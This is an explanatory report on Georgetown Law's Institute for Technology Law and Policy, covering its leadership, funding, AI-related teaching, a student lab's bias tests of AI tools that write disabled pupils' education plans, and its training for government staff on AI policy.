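# The Georgetown Law Institute for Technology Law and Policy and its work on AI

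## What the Institute is, who has led it, and how it differs from Georgetown's other technology centres

The Georgetown Law Institute for Technology Law and Policy, which calls itself the Tech Institute, is a teaching, research and convening centre at Georgetown University Law Center, the university's law school, a few blocks from the US Capitol in Washington, DC. The law school launched it in November 2016. The institute trains lawyers in technology law and teaches public officials how new technologies work and what legal questions they raise. Its professors study how governments should regulate technology, including AI.

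The Institute is small. In its year-end review *2024* (2024), Georgetown Law counted 148 students with a direct tie to the Institute in the 2024–25 academic year, through a degree programme, the student journal or both. Three professors direct it, a current Georgetown Law listing names 17 more as advisers, and a few staff do the daily work. Nearly all public information about the Institute comes from Georgetown Law, which also uses this material to recruit students and raise money. The names and dates are probably accurate, but phrases such as "the leading academic program in the country" are promotional.

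### The founding in 2016

Georgetown Law taught and studied technology in many places before it had an institute dedicated to it. When it announced the Institute on 4 November 2016, Georgetown Law (2016) listed more than 50 existing courses, the Center on Privacy and Technology (founded in 2014), a national security centre, a clinic in which students worked on communications cases, and a contest in which students built software to help people through the justice system. William Treanor, then the dean, told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that each centre dealt with only part of how technology was changing the law. He wanted "an umbrella organization that would bring everyone together."

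The plan was at least seven months old by then, as the law school had advertised for someone to run the Institute in March 2016. According to the advertisement, Georgetown Law's *Executive Director* (2016), the Institute would coordinate the existing centres and start programmes of its own. The director would have to build the Institute's structure, organise its events, help create its degree programmes and raise the money for all of it.

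Alexandra Reeve Givens was the Institute's founding executive director. She came from the Senate Judiciary Committee, where she was chief counsel for intellectual property and antitrust under Patrick Leahy, the senior Democrat. Her work there covered patent reform, trade secrets, net neutrality and merger oversight. Earlier, she was a litigator at a New York law firm.

The opening events followed those interests closely. In the last week of November 2016, the Institute held a patent conference with a centre at Berkeley and joined the Washington mayor's office and Google in a campaign to support women entrepreneurs, according to Georgetown Law's *Georgetown Institute for Technology Law & Policy Launches Journal* (2016). Students also published the first issue of the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*. About 60 people came to the launch reception, where Givens named intellectual property, telecommunications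 policy and access to justice as the Institute's subjects (Georgetown Law, 2016). AI was marginal. The journal's first issue included work on liability for self-driving cars and an explanation of natural language technology for lawyers, alongside articles on drones and data breaches.

### What Givens built, and the first work on AI

Over the next three and a half years Givens built an organisation to carry out the duties listed in the advertisement. She taught the two foundation seminars of the Tech Law Scholars programme, a selective track for students taking the J.D., the first US law degree. CDT's later biography, *Alexandra Reeve Givens*, also credits her with setting the Institute's research agenda. The Institute began to train congressional staff, according to Georgetown University's *Technology for Public Good, Reducing Harm Aim of New University Network*. It appointed Gigi Sohn, a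 former counsellor to the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, as a distinguished fellow, according to the Benton Institute's *Georgetown Law's New Institute for Technology Law & Policy Announces Appointment*. Towards the end of Givens's term, Technical.ly reported, the law school announced two graduate programmes in technology law for the autumn of 2020.

The Institute's sustained work on AI began in 2019 with a project on disability. That April, the Ford Foundation approved $525,000 for a two-year effort to bring disability rights advocates together with people working on algorithmic fairness, which concerns whether software that scores or sorts people treats different groups justly. The grant record is titled *Core support for the Institute for Technology Law & Policy* (Ford Foundation, 2019), so the money probably also covered some of the Institute's general running costs.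 In October the Institute hired Lydia X. Z. Brown, a lawyer and disability justice advocate, to co-lead the project. Georgetown Law's *Justice Catalyst Fellow Lydia X. Z. Brown Joins Institute Project* (2019) described the task as assessing how algorithmic systems affect disabled people in areas including employment and public benefits decisions. Givens also gave the keynote at a workshop on AI fairness for people with disabilities, according to the programme from ACM (2019), the professional society for computer scientists.

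The project addressed why common methods of testing for bias work poorly for disability. Auditors commonly compare a system's results for one group with its results for everyone else, which requires knowing who belongs to the group. Many disabled people choose not to disclose a disability. Givens and Meredith Ringel Morris of Microsoft Research argued in *Centering Disability Perspectives in Algorithmic Fairness, Accountability, & Transparency* (2020) that this makes auditing tools particularly hard to design and operate. Disability also takes so many forms that methods built around a few broad categories work poorly for it.

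Givens left in May 2020 to become president and chief executive of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington non-profit that works on digital rights. Work on algorithmic fairness seems to have moved with her. In its annual report for that year, *Bridging the Divide* (2021), CDT announced that it was expanding its work on algorithmic decisions and people with disabilities, with support from the Ford Foundation. Georgetown Law still listed algorithmic fairness among the Institute's research topics in March 2021, but no longer did by October 2022.

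### Brill, Doss and Roisman

Hillary Brill served as interim executive director, probably during the ten months between Givens's departure and the next permanent appointment, though her Georgetown Law biography, *Hillary Brill*, has no dates for the post. She had worked for eBay and PayPal, advised a member of Congress and founded a legislative advocacy practice.

On 31 March 2021 the law school appointed April Falcon Doss. She had spent more than a decade at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, and had served as senior minority counsel in the Senate Intelligence Committee's Russia investigation. She came to Georgetown from a law firm's cybersecurity and privacy practice. In announcing her appointment, Georgetown Law (2021) listed the Institute's research topics as platform governance, algorithmic fairness, the open internet, privacy-protecting technologies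 and the use of technology in the justice system. She inherited this programme and led the Institute for less than fourteen months.

Doss left to return to the NSA as its general counsel. The Record's *NSA quietly appoints new top lawyer* reported that she started on 23 May 2022 and that the agency gave the appointment little publicity because the post had been in dispute. The dispute began in November 2020, when the outgoing Trump administration gave the post to a political appointee, Michael Ellis. The NSA later fired Doss, and her successor took office in June 2026, according to The Record (2026).

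Natalie Roisman followed on 31 October 2022, after a five-month gap. She is a telecommunications lawyer, a former partner at the firm Wilkinson Barker Knauer and a former president of the Federal Communications Bar Association. Treanor and the professors who welcomed her spoke mostly about fairness, inclusion and accountability. That day, Georgetown Law (2022) named technology governance, access to civil justice and voting rights, patents and public health, and inclusive intellectual property as research topics, but not AI.

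Georgetown Law's review of 2024 described much of the Institute's programme that year as focused on AI, and in November 2025 the Institute launched an initiative on AI and the legal profession under Roisman's leadership. It is hard to tell how much of this shift was her doing. ChatGPT appeared a month after her appointment and turned the whole field towards AI, and Paul Ohm, one of the Institute's faculty co-directors, was teaching a course on AI law by the autumn of 2023. Roisman's own influence is clearer in training and careers. Her biography, Georgetown Law's *Natalie Roisman*, credits her with starting regular career conversations for students and with reviving and expanding the course for government staff, which suggests the course had lapsed.

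She signed the Institute's tenth-anniversary brochure as executive director in spring 2026, and the university's technology network still listed her under that title in August. By December 2025, Treanor, who founded the Institute as dean, had become dean emeritus, and Joshua Teitelbaum was interim dean (Georgetown Law, 2025).

### How the professors and the executive director divide the work

Julie Cohen, Paul Ohm and Tanina Rostain have shared the Institute's academic leadership as faculty co-directors since at least March 2021. All three are full-time professors, and they lead the Institute's large research projects. Cohen and Ohm lead the Governance Stack project with Meg Leta Jones, a professor in another Georgetown department. The project is about redesigning regulatory agencies for the information economy. Rostain leads the access-to-justice work, which includes a fellowship that placed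 technologists in state courts.

The executive director runs the organisation full time. The fullest public account of the job is still the 2016 advertisement, which listed raising money, managing staff and budgets, planning conferences, dealing with the press and keeping the professors informed. It also required a law degree and at least five years of practice in a relevant field. Roisman's role fits this description, and she also leads the initiative on AI and the legal profession with members of the faculty. Mary Pat Dwyer, the academic programme director, runs the student programmes and advises the students.

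This arrangement explains why changes of executive director have disturbed the Institute less than one might expect. In ten years it has had three permanent executive directors and a total of about fifteen months without one, while the same three professors have stayed. The arrangement also means that the Institute has no single line of research. A project begins when a professor wants to lead it and can find the money.

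### Who pays

The Institute's money comes from the law school, government and foundation grants, law firm sponsorships, paid arrangements and events, and private gifts, according to Georgetown Law's *Make a Gift to the Tech Institute*, which also sets out the funding conditions. Apart from scholarship aid, the Institute takes no money from companies or trade associations. If any two of the faculty directors or advisers object to a company's scholarship gift, the money goes to the law school's general scholarship fund instead. Every funder must sign an agreement that the gift gives it no influence and that the Institute may spend the money on work that goes against the funder's interests.

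These terms are strict for a policy centre, but they allow donations from law firms, and many firms that practise technology law have technology companies as clients. In return, sponsors get admission to invitation-only events with the Tech Law Scholars, whom they may wish to hire, and may be invited to speak on panels. The terms also cover only money, so they would not prevent a partnership like the one with Google in 2016, or an invitation to a company's lawyer to give a keynote.

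On disclosure the Institute has promised more than it seems to have delivered. Its gift page states that it lists all donors and the uses of their money on its website and publishes an annual report with the same information. Neither a full donor list nor such a report appears to be public. What can be pieced together is this:

- The Ford Foundation gave the $525,000 of 2019, and $40,000 in March 2023 for a meeting that helped to start the Governance Stack project, under the title *For the convening Redesigning the Tech Governance Stack* (Ford Foundation, 2023).
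- The project's own page, Georgetown Law's *Redesigning the Governance Stack* (2023), credits Ford, the Economic Security Project and two Georgetown sources, a technology programme at the McCourt School of Public Policy and the Fritz Family Fellowship, without amounts.
- The Erika and Allen Lo Endowed Scholarship had supported 11 incoming Tech Law Scholars by the time of Georgetown Law's *Tech Institute Brochure* (2025).
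- A donor list for the whole law school from Georgetown Law shows $150,000 from Lauren and Thomas Van Wazer for law and technology operations and programming. The fund's name fits the Institute, but the list does not mention the Institute itself.

This is not a complete budget, and the largest contributor may well be the law school. Its support falls to zero in the 2030 fiscal year, and the fundraising plan for 2025 to 2029 lists the full salaries of the executive director and the programme coordinator first among the costs that gifts must cover. The law school told candidates in the 2016 advertisement that they would have to raise their own salary after a start-up period, so it has funded the post for longer than it first intended.

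The gift page also says that a donor can name and endow the Institute for $10 million or the Tech Law Scholars programme for $5 million, and that $2 million would endow the initiative on AI and the legal profession. Universities commonly spend 4 or 5 per cent of an endowment each year, so the naming gift would yield about $400,000 to $500,000 annually, enough for a small staff and little else. Roisman appealed for gifts and sponsorship in her anniversary letter (Georgetown Law, 2026), and the Institute still had no donor's name in the brochure.

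### Telling Georgetown's technology centres apart

Georgetown has several bodies with similar names and overlapping subjects. Ten of them belong to the Tech and Society Initiative, a university-wide network for work on technology, ethics and governance that formed around 2019. The Institute was a founding member, and Givens was one of the network's first leaders. The members remain separate organisations. Georgetown Tech & Society Initiative's *People* lists the executive directors of five centres on the network's steering committee: Roisman for the Institute, Emily Tucker for the Center on Privacy and Technology, Helen Toner for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Alissa Cooper for the Knight-Georgetown Institute and Lynn Overmann for the Beeck Center.

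| Centre | Founded | Home | Main activity | Known funding | Approach to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Institute | 2016 | Law school | Training lawyers and officials; legal scholarship | Law school (until fiscal 2030), grants, law firms, gifts | A subject for law and a change in legal work |
| Center on Privacy and Technology | 2014 | Law school | Research and advocacy against surveillance | Foundations, donations, court settlement awards | Avoids the term; studies harms to people |
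| CSET | 2019 | School of Foreign Service | Data-driven analysis for policymakers | $55 million founding grant | A security question |
| Knight-Georgetown Institute | 2023 | University, with the Knight Foundation | Turning research into practical resources for policy and design | $30 million from Knight and Georgetown | One of several issues in online information |
| Beeck Center | Not stated | Not stated | Improving public systems with data and design | Not stated | A tool that governments buy and use |

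Funding explains much of the difference between the centres. CSET opened with $55 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker, and planned to spend its first two years on AI alone, as Friedman reported in *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center*. That grant is five and a half times what a donor could give to name and endow the Institute. CSET could therefore hire analysts to produce studies full time, whereas the Institute relies on professors who also teach. The Knight-Georgetown Institute began with $30 million (Knight-Georgetown Institute, *Knight–Georgetown Institute Appoints Alissa Cooper as Inaugural Executive Director*). It concentrates on the online information environment and on getting other people's research to decision-makers. The Ford Foundation has since added $250,000 for its research on platform governance and design, transparency and competition (Ford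 Foundation, *Core support to the Knight Georgetown Institute*, 2025).

The Beeck Center is the least like a law centre. The Georgetown Tech & Society Initiative's *Contributing Programs* describes the centre's aim as improving the systems that daily life depends on, but does not give its founding date, home school or funder. The Beeck Center and CSET have both worked with the Institute on a series of roundtables about the federal government's use of AI.

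The Institute is most often confused with the Center on Privacy and Technology, which shares its law school and professors. The most likely source of the confusion is The Hoya's 2016 report on the launch, in which the reporter wrote that the centre "will be part of the new institute." The reporter had some reason to think so, since the job advertisement that March had listed the privacy centre first among the bodies that the Institute would coordinate. But in its November announcement the law school treated the two as separate initiatives, and the privacy centre still has its own director and raises its own money. The Center on Privacy & Technology's *Support* explains that the university houses the centre but does not pay for its programmes. Its funds come from foundations, individuals and cy pres awards, which are leftover settlement money that a judge directs to a suitable non-profit.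 The MacArthur Foundation's *Georgetown University Law Center, Center on Privacy and Technology* (2025) records one such grant, of $450,000 over three years.

The two also work differently. The Center on Privacy & Technology is a campaigning organisation that describes its purpose as challenging government and corporate surveillance, with proposals meant for legislators and affected communities. It, not the Institute, produced the 2016 report on police use of facial recognition. The Institute offers officials training that it describes as nonpartisan, and invites regulators, company lawyers and critics to the same events. The Institute also put "AI" in the name of its newest initiative, while Tucker, in an article that the Georgetown Tech & Society Initiative publicised, explained why the privacy centre had stopped using the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in its work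 on the harms of digital technology.

People do move between the Institute and the privacy centre. Nana-Kwabena Abrefah, a 2021 graduate, was a Tech Law Scholar, worked at the Institute and assisted Rostain with research. He now sits on the privacy centre's advisory board, according to the Center on Privacy & Technology's *Nana-Kwabena Abrefah*.

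## Training lawyers to work on and with AI

The Institute trains lawyers through two main programmes: the Tech Law Scholars track for J.D. students and an LL.M., a further degree for people who already have a law degree. A third programme, for people without a law degree, is closed to new applicants. All of these students choose from the law school's technology courses, a growing share of which deal with AI.

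### The routes in

The Tech Law Scholars programme suits people who know before law school that they want to work on technology. Applicants do not seem to need a technical background, as past Scholars have come from journalism, librarianship and the military as well as patent examination and technology design. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Law Scholars Program*, the Institute selects about 25 incoming J.D. students each year. Students can apply only after the law school has admitted them, and part-time students are welcome. The priority deadlines for 2026–27 were 17 April for incoming students and 26 June for transfer students and those entering their second year.

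Scholars take a year-long seminar in each of their first two years. In the first, professors introduce ethical, constitutional and policy questions about technology. The second is about the institutions that make technology policy, and students visit federal agencies, Congress, courts, companies and non-profits. Each Scholar must also complete:

- one core course, such as copyright or information privacy;
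- one advanced course with a paper long enough to meet the law school's upper-level writing requirement; and
- six further credits outside the core list, of which two to four must come from clinics, practicums or skills courses.

None of these course requirements mentions AI. A Scholar could meet them all with classes on copyright and patents.

The LL.M. suits recent law graduates and mid-career lawyers, including those who trained abroad. The 2024–25 class included lawyers from 14 countries, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech LLM Degree*. Students with a US law degree need 24 credits, including 18 in technology law, and foreign-trained students need 20, including 14 in technology law. Students also need a grade average of at least 2.67 in the technology courses and 2.00 overall, according to Georgetown Law's *LL.M. in Technology Law & Policy*. The degree takes one academic year full time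 or up to three years part time, but international students on F-1 or J-1 visas must study full time. Foreign-trained lawyers who plan carefully can also take the courses they need to qualify for the New York bar.

Every LL.M. student completes a capstone. The standard choice is Advocacy in the Digital Age, a two-credit course in which students draft white papers, talking points and comments to regulators. With approval, a student can substitute a research paper, a practicum or an externship, which is unpaid legal work for academic credit. Georgetown Law tells students that an externship counts only if the daily work is connected to technology law and policy.

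The Master of Law and Technology opened alongside the LL.M. and was meant for people without a law degree, such as journalists, product developers and policy advisers. Students took two required courses, one on the foundations of American law and one on digital law and policy, and combined law classes with courses from Georgetown's master's programme in communication, culture and technology. The law school is not accepting applications to the programme for 2026–27, according to Georgetown Law's *Master of Law and Technology (M.L.T.)*, which gives no reason. The closure may well be permanent, since the Institute's 2026 brochure presents only the Scholars programme and the LL.M.

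### How AI entered the curriculum

Paul Ohm first taught Artificial Intelligence and the Law in autumn 2023. By January 2024, Georgetown Law's *Course Offerings* (2024) listed it as one of eight core technology courses, alongside established subjects such as patents and copyright. The course covers how AI strains existing law, through questions such as who pays when a self-driving car injures someone, whether the First Amendment protects a language model's output, and when a hiring algorithm violates civil rights law. Students need no technical knowledge, but they spend several class hours training neural networks, the type of software behind most current AI, and studying the code.

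For 2024–25, Georgetown Law's *Artificial Intelligence* named eight AI classes. Five are about the law and policy of AI:

- Artificial Intelligence and the Law
- Artificial Intelligence and National Security
- Generative AI and the Future of Free Speech & Copyright Law
- Law of Robots
- The Law and Ethics of Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and Robotics

The other three appear from their titles to be about legal work itself: Advanced Legal Writing with Generative AI, GenAI and Big Law, and Legal Skills in an AI-Powered World.

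In spring 2026, Georgetown Law counted 17 courses "focused on AI" among more than 70 technology courses, but did not name them or explain what qualified. This count is not really comparable with the eight of 2024–25, though it is more than twice as high. Three of the earlier eight carried only one credit in the 2023–24 list, against three for Ohm's course, so the number of courses is a poor measure of teaching time. The law school has also rewritten courses that it did not count as AI classes in 2024–25, and its programming courses now include a good deal of AI. Some of the growth is certainly real. For example, the current catalogue has a seminar comparing AI regulation in the European Union, the United States and China that was in neither earlier list.

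### Programming, clinics and the law review

Computer Programming for Lawyers is the most technical of the regular courses. The introductory class teaches Python to students who have never programmed, and anyone who has taken a programming course at university is ineligible. In spring 2026 it met nine times, had nine problem sets and required at least five visits to office hours. It is graded pass/fail. Students learn the fundamentals before they learn to use AI to write code. This order makes sense because lawyers will need to tell when the AI's code is wrong.

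In the intermediate class, students work directly with large language models. They use AI coding assistants, experiment with fine-tuning (training an existing model further to change how it behaves), and may build simple tests of how well a model does legal tasks. They also grade the beginners' problem sets and hold office hours for them, which counts towards their own grade. Ohm must approve each student, and self-taught programmers are eligible.

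The law school's two technology clinics give students experience representing public interest clients. Laura Moy directs the Communications & Technology Law Clinic and Amanda Levendowski the Intellectual Property and Information Policy Clinic. Both are a major commitment, carrying 12 and 10 credits in the 2023–24 list. Georgetown Law's *Institute for Public Representation* describes how students in the communications clinic asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, to investigate Google over children's apps. One of them, Allegra Kauffman, spent much of a semester downloading games from Google's app store to find out what data they collected and whether this violated their privacy policies.

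Students also run the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, which publishes two free main issues a year and short explanations of technologies for lawyers. It had published 202 works by spring 2025, according to Georgetown Law (2025). On 30 January 2024 the journal held a symposium called Artificial Lawyering, where legal scholars, practising lawyers, government technologists, philosophers and librarians discussed how AI would affect the law and the legal profession. The Institute started its own initiative on the same subject almost two years later.

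### A worked example: the Technology Impact Lab

The Technology Impact Lab is a course in which teams of students from across the university investigate a technology policy problem for an outside partner. Ohm and Meg Leta Jones first taught it in spring 2024, with money from the Ford Foundation and New America's Public Interest Technology University Network. Georgetown Law (2023) announced that students would use technical methods such as network traffic analysis, which means recording the data an app or website sends and checking who receives it. The grants also paid for a lab manager, Jon Brescia, who had spent ten years investigating companies' privacy practices.

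Students apply, and the professors choose a group with a mix of technical, professional and policy skills. Georgetown Law's *Technology Impact Lab* lists five parts in each team's portfolio: a summary of findings, a history of earlier work, the implications for the partner, the implications for the wider field, and ideas for further research. The Lab was recruiting again for autumn 2026 and promised applicants "direct partnerships with government agencies," according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Impact Lab* (2026).

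One partner was the office of the Colorado Attorney General, the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate and sue companies under consumer protection law. The students helped the office evaluate children's privacy under the Colorado Privacy Act. The subject was timely because Colorado amended the Act in 2024 to give companies a duty of care towards minors whose data they handle, and the Attorney General began writing detailed rules in July 2025, according to FPF (2025), a privacy think tank. Neither the students' findings on children's privacy nor the exact question they worked on seems to be public.

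The Lab has published related work on AI in Colorado schools, with the Attorney General's staff as a main audience. *From Chalkboards to Algorithms* (Smith, Obinna and colleagues, 2025) examines whether companies selling AI tools to schools were ready for the Colorado AI Act, which was then due to take effect in February 2026, though the state later moved the date. The Act covers systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about access to education. Developers must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by these systems and publish how they manage the risk. If they learn that a system has probably discriminated, they must tell the Attorney General within 90 days.

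For most of the companies, the five students could only read published material. They could test two products, MagicSchool and Playground IEP, because both had online demonstrations. These tools write individualized education plans, the legally binding documents that set out what support a disabled pupil will receive. They take seconds to produce a plan that teachers and specialists normally need several days to prepare.

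The students used three tests. They entered pairs of descriptions that were identical except for one characteristic, such as gender. They entered the same description repeatedly to see whether the plan changed, and they tried to distract the tools from their task. In Mian and Obinna (2025), in *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students*, a shorter account of the results, the main findings were:

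- **Gender.** MagicSchool credited an autistic boy with strengths in technology and science, but not an autistic girl with the same description. Neither description had mentioned any favourite subject.
- **Consistency.** The students never got the same plan twice from the same description. For a Jewish ten-year-old with ADHD, Playground IEP once suggested a quiet space for prayer and another time a monthly religious discussion group.
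- **Individual goals.** Most plans from both tools set the same target, 80 per cent success, whatever the pupil's needs. Critics have long found the same fault in plans written by people.

The evidence of inconsistency is stronger than the evidence of gender bias. If a tool gives a different answer every time, one boy's plan and one girl's plan may differ by chance. To show bias, a tester would have to run each description many times and compare how often the stereotype appeared for boys and for girls. The short report gives examples but not these rates. The full report's appendices include the test prompts and analysis code, so others could run this comparison.

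Smith and colleagues concluded that many of the companies seemed ready to comply. They based this mostly on what the companies had published about themselves, and the only two products the students could test both had problems. Disclosure is therefore weak evidence of how a product behaves, which matters because the law relies heavily on disclosure. They advised schools not to adopt sensitive AI tools widely until staff had been thoroughly trained. Mian and Obinna also proposed that the tools produce outlines instead of finished prose, so that a qualified person has to write the plan. It is unclear whether the Attorney General's office acted on any of this, but the project was demanding training for the students, who read a new statute, tested real products against it and wrote for the officials who would enforce it.

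### The AI and the Legal Profession initiative

The Lab prepares students to work on AI policy, while the AI and the Legal Profession initiative is about lawyers who will use AI whatever their field. Georgetown Law's *Georgetown AI and the Legal Profession (GAILP)* lists the initiative's subjects as preparing students for a changing profession, professional responsibility, job losses and new jobs, access to justice, and modernising the courts. Natalie Roisman and her colleagues also plan to study how employers hire and train new lawyers. This question is pressing for students because firms have traditionally trained junior lawyers on research and document review, which AI can now do. The initiative does not set courses or the law school's AI policies.

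The Institute declines to assume that AI is "either all good or all bad for the profession" and promises to collect the full range of views. The public programme so far leans towards people who already work with AI:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 November 2025 | Launch lunch |
| 19 November 2025 | Student lunch with Faiz Thakur, an LL.M. graduate at the company August AI |
| 29 January 2026 | Private session for faculty and staff on AI in teaching |
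| 19 February 2026 | Workshop on students' unpublished articles, with the law review |
| 25 March 2026 | Panel of four practising lawyers who use AI in client work |
| 7 May 2026 | Meeting with alumni and legal industry leaders in Houston |

The panel discussed ethical problems and practical difficulties, but a lawyer who had tried AI and given it up, or a client harmed by a lawyer's misuse of it, would be a better test of the promise.

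Georgetown Law has described research as part of the initiative's work, but no study seems to have appeared under the initiative's name by June 2026. The closest work is by Jason Tashea, the Institute's AI & the Courts Fellow. Georgetown Law's *Insights* includes his posts on testing AI for use in courts and on access to justice, and a summary of a research agenda that the American Bar Foundation published in 2026, but none of these is labeled as the initiative's work.

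### The casebook

US law students learn most subjects from a casebook, a large collection of court decisions and other legal texts with notes and questions. Ohm is writing one on AI with Margot Kaminski of the University of Colorado and Andrew Selbst of UCLA. It began as the reading list for Ohm's AI course. In January 2024, the three posted that list in *Artificial Intelligence Law, a Casebook* for other professors preparing similar courses.

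Their premise is that AI law is developed enough to teach like any established subject, in lectures with a final exam, and mainly from cases, statutes and rules instead of theory and law review articles. This would have been hard to defend a few years ago, when there was little law specifically about AI. It is more plausible now, partly because so much of the subject is older law applied to new facts, as in Ohm's own course. But the newer law keeps changing. The Colorado AI Act's starting date, for example, moved before the act had taken effect, and a printed chapter on it could soon be out of date.

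In May 2026 the three announced that Foundation Press would publish the book in its University Casebook Series. They also posted a draft table of contents, warning that the topics and their order might change. They planned to finish over the summer, in time for professors to adopt the book that autumn, but it does not seem to have appeared yet. Aspen Publishing released a 1,110-page casebook, *AI Law and Policy*, in July 2025, so theirs will not be the first of its kind, although Georgetown Law had called it an "unprecedented teaching tool."

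### How to judge the training

The Institute publishes how many people it teaches, but very little about what happens to them afterwards. By spring 2025, 232 people had graduated from its degree programmes since 2020, which appears to include the Tech Law Scholars, the LL.M. and the master's for non-lawyers. The Institute does not publish the breakdown, but if about 25 Scholars graduated each year from 2020 to 2024, roughly 107 people completed the two graduate degrees in their first four years, or about 27 a year. It also does not publish how many applicants it turns down.

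The Institute does not publish job placement figures either. Its 2026 brochure says only that Scholars "go on to pursue top jobs in the field," which does not show how many got them. The Institute chose the student and alumni profiles on its website, so they may not be typical. The law school's externship figures are also of little help. In 2023–24, externships were completed by 132 LL.M. students, but Georgetown Law's *Graduate Degrees* places only "several" of them in the technology programme. The one outside endorsement came from Bloomberg Law, which named the Scholars programme among ten finalists in its 2024–25 law school innovation awards. Georgetown Law attributes this to the curriculum, the seminars and the practical training, so it is evidence about the programme's design and not about its graduates' careers.

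Applicants would benefit from asking the Institute how many of last year's Scholars and LL.M. graduates had jobs in technology law ten months after graduating, and what kinds of employer they worked for. The figures should separate US-trained from foreign-trained lawyers, since many foreign-trained lawyers may return to jobs they already had. Even good numbers would need to be compared with those for other Georgetown graduates, because the Institute selects students who were already keen on the field, and some of them would have found such work without the Institute.

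## Informing Congress, regulators and state attorneys general

The Institute also teaches people who already write and enforce the law. It runs a summer course for government staff, has held private meetings on how federal agencies use AI, and has given fellowships to former officials, who wrote mainly for state enforcers. The participants and their publications are fairly easy to trace, but a law or enforcement case that changed as a result is much harder to find.

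### Tech Foundations

The Institute holds its Tech Foundations course on campus during the August recess, when congressional staff have time to attend. The course was originally only for them. The Institute called it "Tech Foundations for Congressional Staff" when it set up the course's current web page in February 2023, and later changed the name to include federal agency staff. An older Georgetown Law page, *Policy*, still uses the earlier name.

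The 2023 Tech Foundations course covered technology policy broadly. Georgetown Law's *Tech Foundations 2023 Speaker Bios and Resources* lists the chief of staff of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), lawyers from a House committee, partners at telecommunications law firms, and privacy advocates. In 2024 the Institute devoted the whole course to AI, and more than 50 government staffers took part, by Georgetown Law's count.

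The 2024 course ran from 6 to 8 August. The first day was mostly about law, according to Georgetown Law's agenda, *Tech Foundations for Government Staff*, with sessions on fairness, elections, copyright, and whether the makers or the users of an AI system should be responsible for the harm it does. On the second day, Paul Ohm and Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, spent 80 minutes explaining the technology. Sessions on foreign regulation, military AI and competition with China followed. The last day covered the government's own use of AI, social media algorithms, and a federal report on "open" models, whose developers let anyone download and run them.

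### A worked example: should Congress license AI training?

One of the longest sessions, at two hours, was about whether Congress should create a compulsory copyright licence for AI training. Anyone who wants to copy a protected work needs the owner's permission, unless an exception such as fair use applies. Under a compulsory licence, the owner cannot refuse anyone who pays a fee set by law or by a public body. Congress created such licences for cable and satellite television and for music streaming, where companies needed rights to so many works that negotiating for each one was impractical.

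AI developers have a similar problem, since they train models on enormous numbers of works with different owners. The staffers considered whether the same solution could work for AI and, if so, whether it should cover only certain kinds of work, such as news, music, or film and television. Kristelia García, a Georgetown law professor, explained the existing licences. She then joined a panel with a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association, the president of the NewsGuild journalists' union, and the legal director of the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge.

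A compulsory licence is attractive mainly because it replaces millions of negotiations with one set of rules. Small developers could buy the same rights as large ones, and a freelance writer with no bargaining power would receive some payment. But owners would lose the right to refuse, which many authors care about more than the fee. Officials would also have to set the price. If it were too low, writers and artists would be subsidising AI companies, and if it were too high, only the largest companies could afford to train models.

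Dividing the money would be harder than in music, where a streaming service can count how often people play a song. A developer cannot easily tell which works contributed to a model's answer. Paying the same amount for every work would reward people who produce a lot of text, whatever its quality.

In August 2024 US courts had not settled whether AI training was fair use. If it is, developers owe nothing and a compulsory licence would give owners money they could not otherwise demand, but if it is not, the licence would take away owners' power to sue or hold out for a better deal. Owners' and developers' views of the licence therefore depend partly on how they expect judges to rule.

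Limiting the licence to a few industries would make it easier to run. Music already has organisations that collect and distribute royalties, whereas film studios are large enough to negotiate for themselves. But a narrow licence would leave out most of the ordinary web pages that developers use to train their models.

The agenda does not record what the staffers or the panel concluded. The panel was a reasonable introduction to the interests of owners, workers and the public, but it included no one from a company that trains large models. Those companies would pay the fees, so staffers would have needed to hear from them elsewhere before drafting a bill.

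### The 2025 and 2026 editions

In 2025 the Institute shortened the course to two days, 6 and 7 August, kept the focus on AI, and admitted some recently departed federal employees. Georgetown Law's *2025 Tech Foundations for Government Staff* (2025) shows that the course paid more attention to the states. Travis Hall of CDT spoke about state AI laws while federal politicians were proposing to suspend them. Another session covered the White House's AI Action Plan, released the month before. Three former federal officials led a workshop on seeing through AI hype and on which uses of AI are illegal or harmful.

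The Institute promised in its spring 2026 brochure to expand the course "in coming years" to state and local government staff. It is unclear whether the course ran in 2026. In August 2026 its web page, Georgetown Law's *Tech Foundations for Government Staff*, still listed the 2025 dates and speakers.

### The Hire, Use, Buy roundtables

Tech Foundations teaches officials about AI policy in general. In 2024 the Institute also joined two other Georgetown centres, CSET and the Beeck Center, to examine how the federal government itself uses AI. With a Rockefeller Foundation grant, they held four invitation-only roundtables for officials, congressional staff, companies, academics and civil society groups. The discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

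The centres published a report on each meeting in March 2025, all under the title *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series*. The main recommendations were:

| Subject | Date and host | What participants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Government as a user of AI | 2024, the Institute | Combine binding rules with standards and guidance; keep people overseeing AI; pay for staff training |
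| Government as an employer of AI talent | 22 August 2024, CSET | Hire faster; define projects before recruits arrive; let staff move in and out of industry |
| Government as a buyer of AI | 9 October 2024, Beeck Center | Adopt flexible governance; manage risk more clearly; check whether AI is needed before buying it |
| Final meeting | 16 December 2024 | Fund AI work properly from the start; publish all agencies' AI disclosures in one place |

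The Institute led the meeting on government use of AI. CSET (2025) reported that participants struggled to define AI. A narrow definition would miss harmful systems, while a broad one would include old software that nobody had thought of as AI. They agreed that AI would help most with tasks such as data analysis and would work better alongside government employees than in place of them.

In their report on government hiring, Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski (2025) found that participants did not think the government had trouble attracting AI specialists. Many specialists wanted to join but gave up because hiring took so long. Those who were hired often had no defined project and ended up doing general IT work. Agencies also tended to give the role of chief AI officer to a senior official who already had another job. One participant estimated that 20 per cent of the AI talent already in government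 goes unidentified, but the report gives no basis for the figure.

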